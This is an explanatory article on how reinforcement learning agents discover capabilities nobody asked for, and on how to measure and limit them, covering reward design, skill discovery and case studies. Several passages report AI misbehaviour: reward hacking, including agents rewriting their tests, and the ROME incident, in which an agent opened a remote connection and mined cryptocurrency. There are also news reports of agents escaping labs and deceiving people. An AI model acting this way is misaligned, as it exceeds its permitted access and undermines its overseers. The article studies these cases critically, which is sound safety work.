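# How reinforcement learning agents discover unspecified capabilities, and how to detect, measure and limit them

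## Reinforcement learning, exploration and unspecified capabilities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot's workspace or a computer with a web browser. Each action changes the situation and may bring a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the agent comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Unlike in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, nobody shows the agent the correct action. Engineers therefore use reinforcement learning for problems whose solutions they cannot write down. For the same reason, a trained agent can learn to do things that nobody asked for, some useful and some harmful.

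### The loop

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In small problems the policy can be a table of numbers, but usually it is a neural network. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to reward become more likely, and the process repeats. The goal is to maximize total reward over the whole attempt, so an action that earns no immediate reward may still be worth taking.

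An agent in a grid maze, for example, can move in four directions. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. To favour speed, the designer sets a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward on the nth move is multiplied by 0.95ⁿ⁻¹. The designer has planned one route of 20 moves, worth 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. But a block is missing from one wall, and the route through that gap takes only 6 moves, which makes it worth about 0.77.

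A classic algorithm for such a maze is Q-learning. For every state s and action a it keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward still to come, and after each move it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, γ the discount factor and α a step size between 0 and 1. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, judged by the latest step. As the update is repeated, the value of the exit spreads backward, square by square, until the estimates show the 20-move route.

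If the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, it would now walk those 20 moves forever. It needs exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. The simplest scheme is to move at random one time in ten. The chance of any particular departure from the usual move is then 0.1 × ¼, or 1 in 40. Suppose the shortcut takes three such departures in a row from the start. The third goes through the gap and puts the agent back on its usual route with three moves to go. The chance of making all three in one attempt is about 1 in 64,000. An agent that trains for 1,000 attempts will almost certainly miss the gap, while one that trains for 100,000 has a roughly 79% chance of going through it at least once. The maze, the reward and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so the designer cannot tell from the reward alone what the agent will find.

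A trajectory records the observations, actions and results of one attempt in order, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. The last checkpoint can miss behaviours that appeared earlier in training and then disappeared. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, saved a simulated robot's policy every 100 attempts and saw behaviours emerge that later training overwrote.

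### When the agent is a language model

The same loop applies to a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and what the model writes next as the action. In each turn, a model with tools writes some reasoning, then either calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, or gives a final answer that ends the attempt. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) writes the trajectory as y = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T), where each a is an action and each o is what the tool returned. A single reward R(y) depends on whether the final answer is right.

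*TRACE* (2026) points out that this reward usually arrives only when the attempt is over. Training then adjusts the probability of the words the model wrote, but not of those the tools returned. In the plain version of the method, an attempt with forty tool calls gets a single reward for all forty. If the model took an odd detour on the way to a correct answer, training reinforces the detour along with the other steps.

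A program often computes the reward, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the simplest form, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the program extracts the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as sources of reward, along with learned judges, which are models trained to score answers. Most of these check only part of what the designer cares about. For instance, a unit test covers only the cases somebody thought to write down.

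A language model explores without a separate rule because it draws each word from a probability distribution, and so produces different attempts from the same prompt. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) collects a batch of attempts at one problem and makes those that scored above the batch's average more likely. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the batch. Unlike the maze agent, which began with no habits, a language model begins with what it absorbed from its training text, and this starting point, the base model, largely determines what it discovers through exploration.

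### What an agent did, tends to do and can do

Suppose the agent in the maze first goes through the gap by chance on attempt 40,000. The update raises the estimate only for the move that crosses the wall. The estimates at the start square haven't changed, so the agent still prefers the long way round.

The agent crossed the gap once, which describes its behaviour on one trajectory. Its propensity is to take the 20-move route from the starting square. If it is placed on the square in front of the gap, with random moves switched off, it will go through every time and reach the exit in four moves. This is a capability, meaning something the agent succeeds at with stated reliability under stated conditions. Further training that begins on the squares near the gap would spread the higher estimates back to the starting square, and the agent would then routinely take the shortcut. Researchers use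 "elicitation" to mean prompting, tooling or further training intended to bring out a model's best performance.

For a language model, the prompt plays the same role as the starting square. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They identify the model with just the function that turns a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) into scores for the next token. Prompts, sampling settings and surrounding software all count as background conditions, so the claim "the model can do X" is incomplete unless it states them. The claim also needs a success condition that matches the ability. In their example, testing a man's ability to spot forged Ming vases by giving him vases from another dynasty is informative only if the two kinds are similar enough.

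Propensity has to be measured differently from ability. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) start from the standard model of ability, in which the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The middle option has the highest expected value, but a system that is too risk-averse or too risk-seeking misses it, even if it can calculate the expected values. Estimates of capability and propensity together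 predicted success better than either did alone.

Tools for measuring AI propensities are still imprecise. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote test items for 28 propensities and had a language model judge which band of levels each item called for. The model's band matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both ends of the band were within one level of the intended ones for 83.2%.

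These distinctions affect what a single record can prove. Suppose someone finds trajectory 40,000 and concludes that the agent can take the shortcut from the start. If the agent tried again, it would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. Even if nobody had searched for the trajectory, one success in one try would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Here someone picked it out of tens of thousands of records, where a chance success this rare would not be surprising.

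Failures can be just as misleading. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in four has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row, and it takes about 300 straight failures to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. For language models, the usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. More attempts do not help if the test conditions are wrong. With random moves switched off, the agent would never cross the gap in a million runs from the start square, although it always crosses when started from the square in front of the gap. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment.

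### What "unspecified" means

A capability can be missing from the designer's goal, from the reward meant to represent that goal, or from the behaviour the designer expects the reward to produce. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) gives the standard illustration, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The goal was to finish the race quickly. The reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that a high score would go with finishing. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite crashing and catching fire.

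| Behaviour | Named in the goal | Written into the reward | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat crosses the finish line | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boat hits targets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boat circles in the lagoon | No | No, though it pays | No |
| Maze agent turns corners cleanly | No | No, though it helps | Yes |
| Maze agent uses the gap | No | No, though it pays | No |

An unspecified capability is one that no designer named as a goal or wrote into the reward, which covers the last three rows. Turning corners is also unspecified, but it surprises no one. Expectation is the hardest test to apply, because the answer depends on whom one asks and on whether anyone recorded it before training. The reward column also needs care, because any behavior that raises the reward is rewarded, even if the designers never specified it. In the boat race, the designers specified a reward only for hitting targets,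 but circling raised that reward too.

The boat's circling in the lagoon is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that does not accomplish what the designer wanted. The learning itself worked. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as an extra reward meant to guide the boat along, and observes that this reward changed the optimal policy to going in circles. The maze shortcut is also a hack if the maze represents a real building in which that wall is solid, because the agent has then learned to exploit a mistake in the file. It is not a hack if the designer just wanted the fastest way out of the maze.

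Careful reward design can only partly address this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. When all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently meet this definition only if one of them is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. When the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable pairs always exist, which is one argument for restricting an agent's behavior as well as designing its reward carefully.

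The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts reward hacking in language models by what the policy exploits, from surface features such as length, to the judge, to the environment, as when an agent rewrites the tests it has to pass. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, distinguishes passing an automated check without a genuine solution from tampering with the check.

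### New behaviour, or rare behaviour made common

When a trained agent does something nobody had seen before, training may have produced the behavior or only made an existing one more frequent. Suppose a base model uses some trick in 1 attempt out of 1,000. At that rate, a training run of 10,000 problems with 16 attempts each would include it about 160 times. If the trick earns reward and each round of updates doubles its odds, after ten rounds it will appear in about half of all attempts. Someone who tested the model ten times before training and ten times after would probably see the trick only after training, and might conclude that training had created it. A trick with a one-in-a-billion chance would probably never occur in that run, and reward cannot reinforce it unless it occurs.

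*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows such a shift in a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems from the American competition AIME. The base model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was rechecking its work, about 0.3 times per response. After training with GRPO, it did so 5.7 times per response, while the number of distinct openings among 16 responses fell from 15.6 to 3.2. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a mathematical toy model, finds that an initially very rare way of reasoning can dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough.

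Researchers disagree about how much of the gain from training comes from amplifying what the base model could already do. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that recent analyses suggest training often sharpens solutions the base model could already reach. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) holds that exploration lets a model discover strategies on its own, and cites the backtracking and self-reflection that appeared in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This is weak evidence that the strategies were new, because the Qwen base model already did the kind of rechecking that "Wait" marks occasionally. However, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that sharpening the base model's own distribution did not consistently recover the improvement on AIME, so this simple kind of amplification does not fully explain the gains either. The distinction matters in practice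 because enough sampling before training could have revealed a rare habit, but not one that the base model lacked.

Anyone responsible for such an agent has several questions to answer, and the earlier ones are best settled before training starts. What have similar agents found that nobody requested? Which skills does the environment allow, whether or not the task requires them? What must the agent never do while it explores, and what will stop it? Once there are records, do they show unexpected behaviour? If so, did training create the ability behind it, or bring out one that the base model already had? What else can the trained agent do? If one of its discoveries is harmful, how far does the harm extend beyond the setting where it was found?

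## What exploring agents have found without being asked

Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might discover, but earlier agents give some idea of what to expect. Many found strategies and physical skills that researchers welcomed. Others collected reward without doing the task, and in one company's training runs an agent took actions unrelated to its task. How people noticed these behaviors matters as much as the behaviors themselves, because the reward often didn't reveal them.

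### Strategies and skills

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had one to three hiders and one to three seekers play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it so that only their own team could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of them. After that, the hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received −10 for straying too far outside the play area, and no part of the reward concerned boxes or ramps.

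The two teams trained against each other, so every improvement on one side changed the problem for the other.

| Games played (approx.) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Run away and chase |
| 25 million | Hiders | Pull boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge and lock them before building |
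| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end once the hiders locked the ramps, since the seekers seemed to have no tool left. Instead, the seekers learned to ride on boxes, which the designers had not foreseen even though they wrote the rule that allowed it. An agent's move action applies a force to its body whether or not the body touches the ground, so a seeker that stands on a box and holds on to it can drive the box along.

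The reward was a poor guide to these behaviors because, when two learning teams compete, a flat reward curve can mean that both are improving or that neither is. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter box riding, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock every box. The researchers instead watched games and tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked. Shelter building showed up clearly in these measurements, but box riding produced only a slight rise in box movement, and the cause would have been hard to guess from that rise alone.

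What the agents discovered also depended on the training setup. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent and the boxes were always the same seven. Without interior walls, the agents reached only four stages, or two if each team also had just one agent. Training with much smaller batches of experience never converged. When the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, could see only what the agents saw instead of the whole arena, the seekers learned to use ramps, but the hiders never learned to lock them away on the same computing budget. A small trial run in a simplified environment can therefore look harmless even when the full run would not.

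In a side experiment, penalizing hiders for coming close to the outer walls delayed an unexpected strategy and changed its form but didn't prevent it. Seekers earned 3 for each pellet of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers hoped to see one large fort around the food. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders had instead learned to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes while the seekers were still frozen at the start of the game. The penalty originally applied only after this opening phase. When the researchers removed it, the strategy appeared in half the time. When they extended it to the whole game, the strategy took twice as long to appear, and the hiders kept to the middle and pushed the seekers with a long box.

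Baker and colleagues tested whether such discoveries amount to general skills by retraining the original hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and agents that had first learned from a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the bonus-trained agents at counting boxes that had moved out of view. At building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final reward as agents trained from scratch but learned more slowly, even though they had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games.

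Agents saved before any tool use emerged also handled objects about as well as agents saved later. The researchers suspect that the network's skills were too entangled for retraining to reuse them. Most of the comparisons rest on three training runs, and the differences are small. Still, the results give little reason to assume that an agent that builds forts in hide-and-seek can build them elsewhere.

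Skills can also come and go within one training run. The robot policies that Groth and colleagues saved every 100 attempts came from SelMo, a method whose only reward is curiosity. A second network, the world model, learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The agent earns more when the prediction is worse:

r = tanh( η · (predicted next state − actual next state)² )

Here η sets the scale and tanh keeps the reward below 1. As the world model learns to predict an effect, causing that effect earns less reward, and other behaviour starts to earn more.

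One of the simulated robots was an arm over a bin with sloping sides and two cubes, and it received no reward for anything it did with the cubes. It first pushed them around, then found that a cube was easier to pick up after being pushed up the slope. After about 15,000 attempts it had settled on the red cube and was lifting it for sustained periods, and after 25,000 it no longer needed the slope. By 40,000 it was carrying cubes out of the workspace, and by 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners.

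The other robot was a humanoid. The simulator ended an attempt if the robot's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright, which cut off falls. The robot learned to balance in about 2,000 attempts. Around attempt 40,000 it learned to catch itself when falling backward, which led it to sit down on the ground without exceeding the 15-degree limit.

The researchers spotted these behaviours mainly by watching. They also ran each saved arm policy 20 times and scored it on reaching and lifting, but such scores only reveal behaviours that someone has already written a scoring function for. Sustained lifting lasted from roughly attempt 20,000 to 35,000 in a run of 100,000, so testing only the last policy could easily have missed it.

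Groth and colleagues used older copies of the policy to help a new one explore as it learned to lift the red cube. They gave it five copies, picked at random from those saved during attempts 10,000 to 20,000 or 20,000 to 30,000. The new policy learned about as fast as one trained with hand-designed helper rewards. Each published timeline comes from a single run, so the exact order and timing may not repeat.

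Some discoveries do not show up as a distinct behaviour. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, with the result of the game as its only reward and no human games to imitate. Its win rate showed that it was strong, but not which ideas made it strong. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the trained network for chess ideas that people might not know. They represented each idea as a direction in the network's internal activity, which they found by contrasting lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected. They kept an idea only if it could improve a weaker version of the network and if AlphaZero's games reflected it better than human games did. Four grandmasters then solved test positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and solved new positions built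 on the same ideas. They did better the second time, though four players are too few to separate the effect of the ideas from that of practice.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, produced an even wider range of unrequested behaviour, but its agents did not learn by reinforcement during the experiment. Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours on a simulated island. Every agent ran on the coding assistant Claude Code with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. It read text descriptions of nearby objects and acted through six commands, such as jump, place and throw. It received no reward or score, and the model's weights never changed, so any reinforcement learning had happened before the study. Every hour the software restored the island and cleared the agent's working context, keeping only the notes and programs the agent had written to its files.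 The nearest thing to a goal was a file that described the agent as curious and easily bored.

The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes, drew patterns on the ground and set up cubes as bowling pins. They also ran tests. One agent had recorded as a fact that the island's rock could not be placed anywhere. It later tried again from a greater height and succeeded, then confirmed that throwing the rock hard produces new cubes. The designers had built in that effect, but some agents also found a technique that the designers had not known their simulator allowed.

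An agent's notes might describe skills it doesn't have, so Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had them. They gave the agents four measurable tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and agents that had spent time on the island generally did better than agents new to it. When they deleted the notes on one technique, performance dropped on the task that needed it. Deleting a false belief improved performance. The study's project page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes an agent whose mistaken rule about placing blocks cut its tower count by an order of magnitude.

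The deletions are good evidence because they alter only one thing and leave the model unchanged. They also show that the discovery is stored in a text file. An agent trained by reinforcement learning stores its discoveries in the network's weights, so nobody can remove one by deleting a line. If an agent keeps notes, an evaluator who starts it in an empty workspace will miss whatever it has learned and written down.

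### Exploits of the reward

The best-known exploit is probably from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent drove its boat in circles in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. OpenAI, which had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, described the exploit in December 2016. The agent would have looked successful on that benchmark, but not to someone who watched it drive the wrong way around the track.

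DeepMind classes the points for hitting targets as reward shaping, and notes that such extra rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based". This means the designer gives each state s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. If we ignore the discount factor γ, a full circle earns nothing, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. CoastRunners gave points for targets but deducted none when the agent turned around. If each target were worth 10 points, every lap past three of them would earn 30.

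A potential-based bonus alone would not have fixed the boat race, because it only works as a supplement to a correct main reward. The game's score did not reward finishing, so someone would have had to add that reward first.

OpenAI suggested training on human demonstrations, adding a little human feedback, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It warned that the last approach could fail because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn to treat leaving the road as minor even where it is dangerous. The post doesn't give the number or length of the training runs, so it shows that an agent can find this exploit but not how readily agents do.

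It can be hard to tell an exploit from a clever strategy. Baker and colleagues report that their agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment, and their examples include box riding and hiders leaving the play area behind a shield of boxes. Riding a box is a good move in a game, but it would be a defect in a simulator meant to prepare a robot for real work, because a robot standing on a real box can't move it across the floor.

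### Actions outside the task

ROME is a language model that Alibaba built on its Qwen3 model for tasks such as repairing software. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes training in which the agent calls tools and runs code inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Each trajectory then receives a score. In a section on safety data, the team describes an incident it had not anticipated.

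Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers where a team was training an agent. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. By comparing the alert times with its training records, the team found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. In the most serious instance, the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine. It also used the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. According to the team, none of this was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

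It makes sense that a firewall caught this before anyone saw it in the training curves. A training curve averages the reward over many attempts, and if the reward depends only on the finished task, an agent that completes the task while also mining gets the same score as one that only completes the task. *Let It Flow* also describes software that restricts each sandbox's network access. The account of the incident doesn't explain whether those restrictions were in force at the time or, if they were, how the traffic got out.

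Other omissions make the incident hard to interpret. The team doesn't report how many episodes or runs were affected, which tasks they involved or how far training had progressed. It quotes none of the agent's logs and gives no comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning, or with the same tasks under a different reward. The team mentions a statistical analysis of its logs but presents only the resulting risk categories, without counts.

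It isn't certain which model took the actions. The account refers repeatedly to reinforcement learning, but it appears in the part of the report on preparing training data and opens with the generation of trajectories. Elsewhere, the report says that stronger models, including Claude and a larger Qwen model, generated trajectories for ROME to learn from. If one of those models took the actions, ROME's reinforcement learning did not cause them.

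The team concludes that the actions were "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". This phrase combines two different explanations. An instrumental action is a means to some end, for instance if the agent mined cryptocurrency because money would help with its task, whereas a side effect serves no end. These explanations lead to different predictions, as do two others that the team doesn't rule out.

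| Possible explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The actions helped to earn reward | Attempts with these actions score higher than other attempts at the same task |
| Training reinforced a useless detour that happened to occur in successful attempts | The actions bring no advantage, but become more common as training goes on |
| The model already had the habit | The actions are about as common before reinforcement learning as during it |
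| Something in the task's files prompted the actions | The alerts cluster around particular tasks or files |

The team reports that the tasks did not require these actions, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. It also saw no clear pattern in the timing of the alerts, which is weak evidence against the idea that training steadily strengthened a habit. The fourth explanation remains open because the team rules out only the task prompts. *Let It Flow* describes drawing programming tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, and it lists malicious files planted in a repository as one attack route.

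The team could probably have checked some of this. ROME's training algorithm assigns credit to separate chunks of an interaction, so if the actions occurred during that training, the records might show whether the mining steps received positive credit. Testing the third explanation would take more work. If the actions occurred in 10 of a million trajectories, and the model was equally prone to them before reinforcement learning, the team would have to run that earlier model about 300,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

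If the team describes the logs accurately, a tool-using agent repeatedly took harmful actions that its prompts did not request. The published evidence doesn't test the hypothesis that optimization explains these actions. The team later built training examples of safe behaviour, but its account of the incident includes no measurement of whether they helped.

### Why striking cases mislead

Most of these agents used something already in their environment, such as a force that works in mid-air, a sloping wall, targets that reappear or a route to the internet. Inspecting the environment before training could therefore reveal some of these openings. But agents may not usually find a given opening, and published cases are a poor guide to how often they do.

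If teams only write up training runs that produce something bizarre, the number of published cases doesn't show how often this happens. A thousand teams that each train one agent, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a bizarre result, would publish about ten cases. A hundred teams with a one-in-ten chance would publish about the same number. Duller finds, such as the duplicate messages that turned up during training on the board game Diplomacy, are easier to leave out.

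Selection also happens inside a study. The six stages of hide-and-seek come from versions with random walls, and less varied versions produced fewer stages. The MIT paper illustrates life on the island with Agent 9, which climbed the highest peak and spelled out its name in cubes. But Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its thirty hours laying out patterns.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The group found it harder than expected to get models to hack rewards through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize reward hacking from one problem to the next. When the group trained models on examples instead, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized much more readily. Findings about one family of models may therefore not apply to another.

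News coverage can attribute a motive to an agent without evidence. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the ROME incident to a general audience in March, and its headline suggests a deliberate escape. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* noted that ROME had made no conscious decision, but explained the mining as a way to achieve a high score. The team's account of the incident contains no evidence that mining raised the score.

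In a review of more than 200 documents, published by AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), Reuters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models showed behaviour such as deception, replication or testing of boundaries. Most cases came from controlled experiments, many of which researchers had designed to expose failures. Reuters found no evidence that such agents had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. ROME may be an exception, depending on what counts as an escape. The agent connected to an outside machine, but the team does not describe the model copying itself there.

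Published cases can also understate the problem. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that incidents in China might not be publicly reported. Some incidents with American agents are public. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI agents escaped a laboratory in 2026 and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and Australia said in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Companies can disclose only what they detect, and Alibaba's team might have had nothing to report if a firewall had not triggered an alert.

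To estimate how often agents make such discoveries, researchers also need to count the agents that did not. Of the thirteen agents that Cloos and colleagues studied on the island, twelve recorded how to get onto high ground by combining jumping and moving, eight recorded reaching the highest peak, and seven recorded that jumping before a throw sends a block higher.

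## Learning skills without a task reward

Designers can inspect an environment in advance by letting an agent explore it before it has a task and learn as many different behaviours as it can. Researchers call this unsupervised skill discovery, and most use it to help agents learn later tasks faster. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) also notes that it is hard to know which tasks an agent should be able to learn in an unfamiliar environment, and that skill discovery partly answers this question. A designer can replay the learned skills and watch what the agent does.

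A skill is a learned behaviour that someone can call up again, here by giving the policy a label z along with the state. The training program draws a label at the start of each attempt and keeps it throughout. The labels mean nothing at first, and there is no task reward, so training needs another signal to make each label stand for a different behaviour.

### Measuring control

The usual signal comes from the mutual information between the label Z and the states S that the agent reaches:

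I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the label before seeing where the agent went, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose a robot has four equally likely skills, and each ends in a different room. An observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which skill the robot used. Seeing the final room removes all of it, so the mutual information between skill and room is 2 bits. Now suppose two of the skills both end in the kitchen. Half of all attempts end there, and the observer is left with 1 bit of uncertainty in those cases because the two skills are equally likely. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information falls to 1.5 bits.

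Empowerment is the largest value that I(S;Z) can take over all ways of choosing among the skills. When C and D lead to the same room, the robot can raise I(S;Z) from 1.5 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, by choosing them less often, so that it ends up in each of the three rooms a third of the time. Empowerment is therefore a rough measure of the size of an agent's repertoire, the set of distinguishable outcomes it can reliably bring about. If the floor were so slippery that every skill ended in a random room, the robot would still visit all four rooms, but its empowerment would be zero.

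A method that learns how often to choose each skill can end up training only a few of them. Eysenbach and colleagues found this when they tested an earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. It chose the more diverse skills more often, so the others got no training, and it soon sampled only a handful. Their own method, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), chooses every skill with equal probability throughout training.

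### The DIAYN reward

To turn mutual information into a reward, DIAYN starts by writing it as an average over attempts:

I(S;Z) = E[ log p(z|s) − log p(z) ]

The designer knows p(z), the probability of drawing label z, because the designer set it. Nobody knows p(z|s), the probability that the label was z given that the agent is in state s. DIAYN therefore trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess the label from the state. Its guess q(z|s) takes the place of the unknown probability, and the agent receives

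r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely labels, −log₂ p(z) is always 2. If every skill has its own room, a well-trained discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 1, so log₂ q(z|s) is 0 and the reward for each skill is 2 bits. If skills C and D share the kitchen, the rewards are as follows:

| Skill | Final room | q(z\|s) | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Office | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
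| B | Workshop | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| C | Kitchen | ½ | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| D | Kitchen | ½ | −1 + 2 = 1 |

The average is 1.5 bits, the same as the mutual information. (DIAYN uses natural logarithms, so 2 bits would appear as about 1.39 in its training curves, and 1.5 bits as about 1.04.) If D moves to the empty fourth room, both C and D earn 2 bits, so the reward discourages skills from overlapping.

The average reward cannot exceed the true mutual information, and the two are equal only when the discriminator's predicted probabilities match the true ones. An untrained discriminator that always assigns each of four skills a probability of ¼ gives them all a reward of 0, even if each skill ends in a different room. A low reward can therefore mean that the discriminator needs more training, even though the skills are already distinct.

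The example scores only the final room, but DIAYN scores every state along the way. Skills can still overlap for part of an attempt. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. It learned skills that all went down the hallway and then separated in the room, because the later reward made up for the early steps, when the discriminator couldn't tell the skills apart.

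On half-cheetah, DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though none of its skills made it walk in a straight line. On several standard tasks, at least one skill solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. Eysenbach and colleagues then took the best skill for each of three simulated robots and trained it further with the task reward. This was faster than training a new policy, not counting the steps spent on discovery.

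### When tiny differences are enough

The DIAYN reward doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If the robot never left the office and stopped at four spots a centimetre apart, a discriminator with precise coordinates could still identify the label every time, and each skill would earn the full 2 bits. An agent with a computer could earn just as much by creating a file with a different name for each label. Once the discriminator recognizes every label, exploring further doesn't increase the agent's reward.

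Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that two skills can be told apart by a slight difference in states without being meaningfully diverse. They therefore add a small reward for acting randomly. A skill that moves erratically has to stay well away from the others, or it will sometimes wander into states where the discriminator misclassifies it. This helps, but later researchers found that methods based on mutual information often learned static or barely moving behaviour.

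DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills) instead looks at the changes that a skill causes. Sharma (2020), in *DADS*, describes a network that predicts how the state will change, given the current state and the active skill. The reward is high when different skills change the environment in different ways and the network can predict what each one will do. This corresponds to splitting mutual information the other way round:

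I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The first term favors varied outcomes overall, and the second favors outcomes that are predictable once the label is known. In the shared-kitchen example, the robot ends up in the kitchen half the time and in each of two other rooms a quarter of the time. H(S) is then 1.5 bits and H(S|Z) is 0, so the difference is again 1.5 bits.

With DADS, Ant learned to gallop and skip, a simulated humanoid learned several gaits, and a robotic hand learned different ways to rotate an object. A more data-efficient version trained a real four-legged robot, D'Kitty, from scratch. The prediction network lets a planner chain skills and choose the sequence with the highest predicted reward, without further training. A designer could use the same network to predict where a skill leads.

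Rewarding predictability rules out random thrashing, but a tiny movement can be perfectly predictable, so DADS doesn't fully solve the problem of scale. It may also miss behaviour that someone looking for hazards would want to see. If the agent can tip over a shelf but the contents scatter differently each time, the network predicts the result poorly and the skill gets less reward.

### Measuring distance in time steps

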